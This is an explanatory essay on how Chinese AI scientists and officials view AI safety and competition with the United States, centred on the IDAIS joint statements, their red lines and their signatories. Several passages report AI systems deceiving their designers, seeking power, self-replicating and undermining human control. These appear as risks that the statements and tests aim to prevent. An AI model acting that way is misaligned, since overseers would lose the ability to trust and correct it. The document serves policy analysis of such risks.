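# Chinese AI scientists on safety and on competition with the United States

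## Who is speaking, and what calling AI a race can mean

Since 2023, leading Chinese AI scientists and the founders of Chinese AI companies have spoken publicly about the dangers of advanced AI and about China's competition with the United States to build it. Much of the foreign interest in their views comes from an argument in American AI policy, which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lays out in four steps in *How China Thinks About AI*: the United States should slow AI development before it builds something that escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does too; China won't slow down; therefore, the United States can't.

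According to the show notes for *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution made after its host spent two weeks in China in July 2026, about half of all American arguments over AI policy end with the reply "but China". The figure is rhetorical, but Thompson also reports hearing this reasoning often, frequently from people in the industry who first admitted that they were not experts on China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations holds a firmer version of this view. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, McGuire predicted that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". McGuire advised keeping the talks narrow and pressing hard with export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

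The claim that China won't slow down is a forecast based on beliefs about what Chinese leaders, companies and scientists want. How much those wants matter depends on the kind of standoff the two countries are in. Thompson asked several specialists whether American labs face a prisoner's dilemma with China, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, answered that the dynamic is real. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Chinese opinion would then make no difference, because America would keep racing even if China stopped. The four-step argument implies a milder situation, in which a country would slow down if it could trust its rival to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and in it the rival's real preferences matter a great deal. A Chinese official could make the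 same four-step argument about the United States.

### The speakers

The academics and institute heads mostly work in state institutions or close to them. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed non-profit laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory.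 In 2026 Zhou also became chair of an official group on AI safety standards, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

Company heads answer to investors and customers as well as to officials. Liang Wenfeng founded and runs DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook financial markets in January 2025. Within weeks he had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, is also a Tsinghua professor and so belongs partly with the academics.

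These nine are a small, well-connected circle, and at least five of them, including Zhou Bowen, hold or have held posts at Tsinghua. They are also people who choose to talk, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao, Xue and Zeng are also all affiliated with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. The institutions presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie paper that draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

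CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies. Tsinghua is at its centre, and the association's listed address and telephone number are there. The Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry also belong to it. One of those two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to argue for industrial development against the safety camp. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is one of the association's leading figures.

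CnAISDA has little authority. It represents China in international conversations and advises the government, but it cannot regulate Chinese models and shows few signs of taking on their testing, though some member institutions run their own safety evaluations. The association's leaders say they have official backing. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship, and they suspect that the support comes mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* forecast that a new China-led world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as the country's main channel for engaging abroad. A warning from a CnAISDA member therefore shows that an expert with access to officials can hold such a view openly, but not that the government shares it.

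### What counts as a race

People use the word "race" for beliefs that lead to quite different policies. In the strict sense, *race framing* is the view that the United States and China are competing for a lead so valuable that speed should outrank caution. Someone who said, "Whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate the century, so we can't stop for safety tests," would be expressing this view. (Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people across most mental work.) Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, is a real American example. As Sheehan recounts it to Thompson, Bessent believes that a China with superintelligence could wreck America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold the country in permanent subservience. Sheehan doubts that China could do this, and says that specialists in nuclear security also find it hard to believe.

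*Catch-up framing* is the view that Chinese developers are behind and should close the gap, without the claim that the first to arrive wins lasting dominance. Another invented example is "The American labs are a year ahead of us because they have more chips, and we have to make up the distance." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow the results of American labs' work on the hard problems of alignment and security. This attitude differs from racing, though it might worry a safety researcher just as much.

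*Shared-risk framing* is the view that advanced AI endangers both countries, so both gain from cooperating on safety. Someone expressing this view might say, "A system that escapes control in California is a danger in Shanghai as well, so the two governments should agree on tests."

We can't tell which view a speaker holds just from their ambition to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot both state AGI as their goal, and Chorzempa, a self-described outlier, thinks Chinese firms take it more seriously than most observers believe. But a firm can want AGI because its rivals want it, or because it expects to sell it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to picture AGI arriving through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often picture a sudden explosion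 in software. Building AGI first is probably worth less if it arrives slowly.

One person can also hold more than one of these views. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in a November 2026 interview, Bessent praised an agreement with China to keep humans in military decisions and also urged American labs to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Similarly, a Chinese founder can be sincere both in wanting to close the gap and in warning of a common danger.

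### Reading public speech in China

In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, offers a working rule for judging how far to take such remarks at face value. Experts who know the system generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and a prominent figure will sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the top leadership has not yet settled on a view, intellectuals have considerable leeway to comment on their own fields, so what they say there is some indication of what they think.

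Elmgren also addresses the suspicion that Chinese talk of AI safety is a show for foreigners. Most of the remarks in the essay come from Chinese-language sources on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English, which would be an unlikely way to fool Americans. This is a good answer to that suspicion, but speakers in Beijing also have domestic listeners to impress, including officials and funders. Elmgren grants that some experts may take up the subject to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technologists, and thinks this is more likely when their engagement is recent and limited.

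Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, is less trusting and attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". On this account, an expert who never criticises the national drive for AI may agree with it or may think it unwise to object, and silence is poor evidence of either. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Elmgren's concerns what experts say and Wang's concerns what they leave out.

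The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a call for AI *anquan* may concern a model that escapes its developers' control, a network open to hackers, or a chatbot that embarrasses the Party. For years senior leaders used a stock phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control more than technical safety. Singer and colleagues found the same range in the work of Chinese evaluators, who test for output harmful to China's national image and, in some cases, for help with making dangerous chemicals. CnAISDA's Chinese name translates as a research network for AI "development and *anquan*", with development first, while its English name puts safety first.

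A practical way to resolve the ambiguity is to look at which hazard the speaker names. When a scientist talks about models that deceive their users, the ambiguity mostly disappears. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, a minister of state security, called for a "comprehensive security barrier", and that phrase remains ambiguous.

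### The official position in autumn 2026

Since July 2026 China's leadership has had a stated view on loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI stays under human control. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that collects Chinese statements favourable to cooperation. It was Xi's first time attending the conference, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. According to the official Chinese account in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said at the White House on 24 September that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more scope to cooperate, and that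 each should play to its strengths instead of guarding against the other.

Chinese support for keeping AI under human control has not extended to slowing its development. Catherine Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Chinese officials dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Yet Thorbecke also points to a new official safety framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

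The date of an expert's remark therefore affects how much it shows about the expert's private convictions. A scientist who warned of loss of control in autumn 2026 was saying something Xi had already made politically safe to say. The same warning in 2023 took only a little more independence, because in July of that year China's ambassador to the United Nations was already telling the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". A call for China itself to slow down, made after officials had answered the American proposals, would be stronger evidence of private conviction than either warning.

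After Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The November round is the "next" one because the Chinese side had already counted a September meeting as the first. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026), and China's commerce ministry described their talks as the first AI dialogue under the trade-talks mechanism (quoted in Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

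According to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to start with basic questions about what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. The two sides would then discuss which incidents to report and how quickly. Bessent described a similar agenda to reporters, saying the session in Shenzhen would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

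It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced their agreement on military decisions, but the AsiaOne report mentions no separate meeting of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November, without mentioning that it had been held. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

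## Joint statements signed by Chinese scientists, 2023 to 2026

Chinese and Western scientists had been holding their own talks on AI safety for almost three years when Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York in September 2026. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal (also a Turing Award winner) and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The meeting grew into a series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and participants have issued a signed statement each time. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, now organises the meetings.

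The first statement appears in full, in English and Chinese, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre. The statement's 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions, wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to define red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have, and to immediately shut down any system that crossed one. They said that governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, had a responsibility to "rein in reckless competition".

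All four founders had signed the same demands, but in their personal remarks in the same announcement, only the two Westerners, Bengio and Russell, pressed those that could stop a company from building a system. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell said that those who couldn't should not build at all. Zhang spoke of investing heavily in safety research, and Yao of working together as a global community.

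### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as local partner. According to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists compared research agendas and possible regulations on the first day, and agreed on a statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers wrote that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but they had an interest in saying so and did not name any of the officials. The Financial Times, in *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks*, interpreted the officials' presence as tacit endorsement.

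In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five red lines and said they would add more:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
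- Weapons: no system should make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical arms.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

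The other rules depend on the rule against deception, because a regulator can't test for power seeking in a model that hides it. The terms "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" would all need definitions, and the rules would still let a laboratory use an AI to help build that AI's successor as long as people approved.

The signatories also set out how governments might enforce the red lines. A developer in Beijing, for example, would register with the Chinese government if it planned to train a model above a threshold of ability or compute (the computing power used in training). Registration would give the government sight of the model and some means of stopping its spread. The developer would then have to show convincingly, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that the model will not cross a red line. An international audit would check whether China's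 rules met a global standard. If they didn't, China's developers could lose access to foreign markets.

The signatories added that AI developers and government funders should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. A developer that now spends 5 per cent of its research budget on safety would have to cut its other research spending by about 30 per cent, unless its total budget grew.

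The signatories did not mention a race between the United States and China, or name either country, anywhere in the statement. Their model was the Cold War, when scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The omission is weak evidence of what they believed, because people from rival countries could hardly have agreed on a sentence that blamed one of them. The measures they asked for are better evidence. Registration, a burden of proof and a large diversion of research money would all slow a developer trying to move fast, and someone who believed that the winner of a race would take everything would have good reason not to ask for them.

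The Chinese signatories' motives may have been partly tactical. In March 2024 the laboratories nearest to any threshold were American, so rules that slowed them would have suited China as it tried to catch up. But signatories with purely tactical motives had no need to ask for registration inside China or for a third of Chinese research money.

### Counting the Beijing signatories

The official list, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has 24 names under the Beijing statement, and 13 of them are Chinese. Three come from Tsinghua University: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. Another three come from the Beijing Academy of AI: Huang Tiejun, its founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang and its director Wang Zhongyuan. Zeng Yi signed from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Yang Yaodong, who heads an alignment laboratory, from Peking University.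 Four are from business: Zhang Peng of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI; and Edward Tian, an investor who chairs the software group AsiaInfo. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, makes thirteen, though the list gives no post for her. (Another list, on the host organisation's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, adds a 25th name, that of a Safe AI Forum co-founder, which leaves the Chinese count unchanged.)

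Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot signed in Beijing, although Alibaba and Tencent did sign a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Their absence may not mean much, because nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta signed either. Nearly all the 11 signatories from outside China were academics or worked for non-profits, so China's AI companies were better represented than America's on this occasion.

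### Venice, Shanghai and London

In Venice in September 2024, the participants discussed how one country can know that another is keeping its commitments, a problem the Beijing plan had mostly left aside. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) takes its title from an idea already in the Oxford text, that everyone benefits from AI safety and so governments should pay for it and share it. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities".

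With that phrase, the signatories acknowledged that a competition was under way without calling for its end. A Chinese scientist could therefore sign the statement in good faith and keep working to close the gap with the American laboratories. However, the signatories also wanted states eventually to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

Under the Venice plan, developers would test their models against early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be nearing a red line. If a model passed a threshold, its developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.

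Countries would then need ways to verify such claims across borders. The signatories suggested third-party audits, tamper-evident software records and, eventually, mechanisms built into AI chips. If the rivalry is an assurance problem, solving it requires verification. Endorsing the chip mechanisms was somewhat delicate for the Chinese signatories, because the most advanced chips were American designs already under export controls.

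In their statement from the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies this as the main change from earlier statements, which had treated such risks as largely in the future. The participants called for safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Afterwards they met senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

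The Shanghai list of signatories includes two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps write China's AI standards and evaluate the country's models. Two researchers from Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was a co-host, are also on the list. Zhou took part but is not listed.

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about people who misuse AI. Its statement, reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), predicts that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and that biological misuse will follow more slowly. Loss of control, which was central in Shanghai, appears only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

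Unlike the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, the London statement names the United States and China. Its signatories wrote that leading AI jurisdictions had a particular responsibility to coordinate, "the US and China in particular". Terrorists and lone attackers are an easier subject for the two governments than each other's laboratories, because neither government has to accuse the other.

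Some of the demands in the London statement would heavily affect Chinese developers. The signatories wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to require testing before deployment and delayed release of models with dangerous cyber abilities. They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, because nobody can recall these models after release. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model. Tsinghua published the statement on its website in both Chinese and English, so the audience was not only foreign. The two versions match closely, apart from a slip near the end, where the stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

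| Meeting | Main subject | Signatories from Chinese institutions | Chinese company signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on frontier AI | 4 of 19 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | 13 of 24 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (AsiaInfo) |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a public good; verification | 11 of 31 | Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
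| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | 15 of 32 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others | None named by Tsinghua |

These counts include Fu Ying and leave out Chen Xin, a doctoral student in Zurich. The Venice figure follows the official list, which omits Zhang Ya-Qin, although he attended and the host organisation's page marks him as a signatory. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders as signatories, so it is unclear whether anyone from a company signed in London. StepFun, on the Shanghai list, is a Chinese start-up that develops large models. A researcher from the American company Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai.

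### The open letters

Chinese scientists also signed letters that were open to anyone of sufficient standing. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi signed two of the earliest. The first, in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The second, a single-sentence statement in May 2023, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of CnAISDA, the Chinese signatures on the extinction statement helped make AI safety a respectable policy concern in China.

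Four of the regular IDAIS signatories, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie organised and launched during that year's United Nations General Assembly. Signatories urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline now less than a month away. The organisations that signed include the Beijing Academy of AI, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. A company's signature is a stronger endorsement than an employee's, but this text was easier to sign than the Beijing statement because the campaign endorsed no particular red lines.

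In a comment supporting the call, Bengio wrote of a "current race" towards ever more capable systems. Zeng's comment didn't mention a race. He wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase from Confucian philosophy, and that it would take the world to save the next generations.

The most demanding of the letters, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the statement, compares who signed it at eight leading AI companies in *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Zhang Peng of Zhipu was the only chief executive of the eight to sign. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, none of them from the company's leadership.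 Nobody had signed from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

Chinese scientists have also joined more specialised efforts. Yao and Zeng signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* from NTI, an American security non-profit. It warns that AI could help people build biological weapons. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zhou Bowen sat in an individual capacity on the steering committee for Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a shared agenda for safety research.

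### What a signature is worth

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* welcomed the signatures of Zhipu's Zhang Peng and ByteDance's Li Hang on the Beijing statement, since neither had previously voiced major concern about the dangers of frontier AI. But it also pointed out that the statement contained nothing binding, so it did not commit either company to any concrete measure.

Signatories may also hold milder views than the text they sign. Within about two weeks of the Beijing meeting, Zhang Hongjiang told a Chinese round table that at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research spending should go to safety. That is a bold figure for a Chinese technology executive to offer in public, but it is less than half of the one third called for in the statement he had just signed. Zhang Ya-Qin also proposed less than a third. A group statement probably reflects the strongest position its members will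 accept, and their separate remarks are a better guide to their individual views.

Someone who thought the danger was nonsense would also have had little reason to attend. We can't infer from thirteen Chinese signatories what share of Chinese researchers agree.

Repetition makes the signatures harder to dismiss as politeness, because people who sign to please a host don't usually keep coming back for more than two years, especially as the claims get stronger. Across the first four meetings, 25 people from Chinese institutions gave 43 signatures. Eleven of them signed more than once and account for 29 of those signatures. All four Chinese signatories from Oxford signed again in Beijing, and Yao has signed all five statements.

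Repeated signing is much less common among companies. Zhipu's leaders have signed repeatedly, in Beijing, in Venice and on the superintelligence statement. ByteDance and StepFun each appear once on the first four lists, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot do not appear. The statements are therefore decent evidence about a circle of senior academics and one large developer, but provide almost no evidence about the rest of the industry.

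Officials' attendance shows mainly that the subject was permitted, not that the government had adopted the scientists' proposals. In July 2025, around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had signed three IDAIS statements, met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao was also there. Chen spoke of coordinating development with safety, but Concordia AI observed that the official account doesn't reveal which dangers they discussed.

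The specific demands matter more because other people can act on them or be seen not to. In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and strategic deception. These cover most of the Beijing list, though the framework has no separate red line for power seeking. In an accompanying technical report, researchers tested 18 leading models for signs of crossing the lines. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the statements in Venice and Shanghai, so some of the people who called for tests worked at an institution that then ran some, although testing a model is much easier than holding it back if it fails.

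## What scientists say on their own account, and what surveys add

The clearest statement on the race question came from Xue Lan, who studies public policy and does not build AI. On 29 April 2026, Xue and Zeng Yi remotely joined a Capitol Hill discussion hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders on the existential threat from AI. On geopolitics, Xue said that the first thing to change was "the inaccurate narrative that U.S. and China are engaged in an AI race". The newsletter Pekingnology published the full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

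In the same answer, Xue acknowledged competition, describing "a global race" to develop the best model that is safe, reliable and useful. In his view, companies anywhere can compete because, although most leading AI companies are now American or Chinese, disruptive innovation has overturned the order in other industries and could do so again. This undercuts the race framing, since a lead that a newcomer can wipe out is hardly worth abandoning caution for. Still, a contest to build the best model rewards speed, and Xue did not suggest that Chinese companies should slow down.

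Xue also spoke openly of "geopolitical rivalry," which he said made it very hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together. He proposed looking for "safe zones" where both countries have an interest in working together, starting with safety standards and technical protocols. He thus described the competition in different terms and added an argument about shared risk.

In Brookings' June discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one speaker took the opposite view of China, saying that it has "a political and economic imperative" that revolves around a race, while in the United States the race is more a justification for policies chosen on other grounds. The speaker was describing what drives the country, and Xue was mostly describing companies, so both could be partly right.

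### The American reaction

Hostile coverage began before the panel met. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and pointed out that Xue chairs a committee backed by China's science ministry. Brecca Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, described both guests as closely linked to the Communist Party. After the panel, a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Less than five months later, Bessent discussed AI with He Lifeng in New York.

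The critics were right about the state ties, which matter because talk of a race is one of the main American arguments for export controls. A Chinese government adviser therefore has good reason to call it inaccurate, whatever he believes. That motive less easily explains the rest of what the two men said. Zeng told the panel that he, Xue and their fellow panellist Max Tegmark of MIT had backed the 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which goes well beyond Chinese policy. Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026), later described the event on its website as a joint warning about potential existential risks.

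### Zeng Yi and the limits of proof

Zeng was the more alarmed of the two. He said there is still no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. In his view, whether people lose control depends on whether they hand decisions to AI and whether they can tell when and how to step in. Faster systems make that judgment harder, because the harm may be done before anyone notices.

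Zeng then drew on mathematics to argue that a provably "100% safe AI" may be impossible. In the early twentieth century, David Hilbert hoped to show that mathematics was complete, consistent and decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure could settle any question in it. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that this could not be done. Zeng inferred that the realistic aim is to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful.

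The theorems support a weaker claim. No single procedure can check every possible program, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program behaves well under stated assumptions. A more practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to define "safe" precisely enough to prove that a system acting in the world is safe. Zeng hedged his claim with "may" and "maybe", but it is still in some tension with the Beijing red lines statement he signed, which listed mathematical proof among the ways a developer could show that a model was safe.

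Much of what Zeng said would be unfamiliar to Americans used to warnings about superintelligence. He thinks present-day AI could cause a catastrophe simply because people believe it understands them. His institute sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart to each in human behaviour, which is why he calls AI a mirror. He disagreed with another panellist, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, about how pessimistic to be about the future. Zeng thinks a superintelligence could turn out "super altruistic" if people learn to treat other species better and design AI differently. He told Sanders he was not against powerful AI.

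Sanders also quoted Andrew Yao, who was not on the panel, as saying that AI poses "existential risks". In July 2025, Yao signed the Shanghai statement, which includes a more specific worry that AI systems will deceive people.

### Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo

Huang Tiejun has written about these questions for longer than most people in the field, in China or elsewhere. In a Logogram essay, Karson Elmgren traces Huang's views back to a 2015 article about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain and recursively improve itself. Huang was hopeful about it then, but wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He has usually predicted that AGI will arrive around 2045.

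In 2023 Huang signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but by mid-2025 his position had changed. When an interviewer asked whether pushing both capability and safety was contradictory, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the characters for spear and shield.) He gave no sign of regretting his signature, and claimed in the same interview that the letter was the reason GPT-5 had not yet come out. Elmgren finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

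Under the shield argument, safety doesn't conflict with catching up, because a laboratory can go as fast as it likes as long as someone is also working on defences. Huang has said that investment in responding to risks should match the enthusiasm for development, though he doubted this was achievable. His own Beijing Academy of AI has not been a major producer of safety research, according to Elmgren.

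Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more, with one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Zhou's main idea is the "AI-45° Law", under which capability and safety should rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. He has often complained that safety work lags behind. If it does, the rule can be met either by holding capability back or by speeding safety up, and it does not favour either option. Applying the rule also requires a common scale for capability and safety, which nobody has.

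Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, worries about more immediate problems. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, he said that people had once expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that are unreliable and hard to explain, and about deepfakes and biased algorithms. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. He has since said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should face restrictions. Zhang is also chief scientist of the AI security company RealAI, which gives him a commercial reason to stress these problems.

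Elmgren thinks all three men are broadly reasonable about the dangers but often vague about the details. In a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, Huang and six colleagues use "consciousness" in one place for something like the ability to learn efficiently and in another for a tendency to evade human control. They recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then say in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult. Zhou's roadmap for safe AGI lists some research goals as if they were working techniques. SafeWork-R1, his laboratory's "safe by design" model, does not obviously differ from models trained in the standard way. To Elmgren, these seem like ideas that have not had much rigorous debate.

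That criticism is fair, but it applies more to the depth of these scientists' views than to their sincerity. Huang's 2015 article came before there was much of an international safety community to impress, and the Carnegie Endowment dates the first concerns among a small group of Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. The main problem is that the vagueness makes it hard to tell what these scientists would support if safety required China to give something up. Zeng has named something he would stop, Huang would rather not stop anything, and Zhou's rule can be read either way.

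### Fear of the rivalry itself

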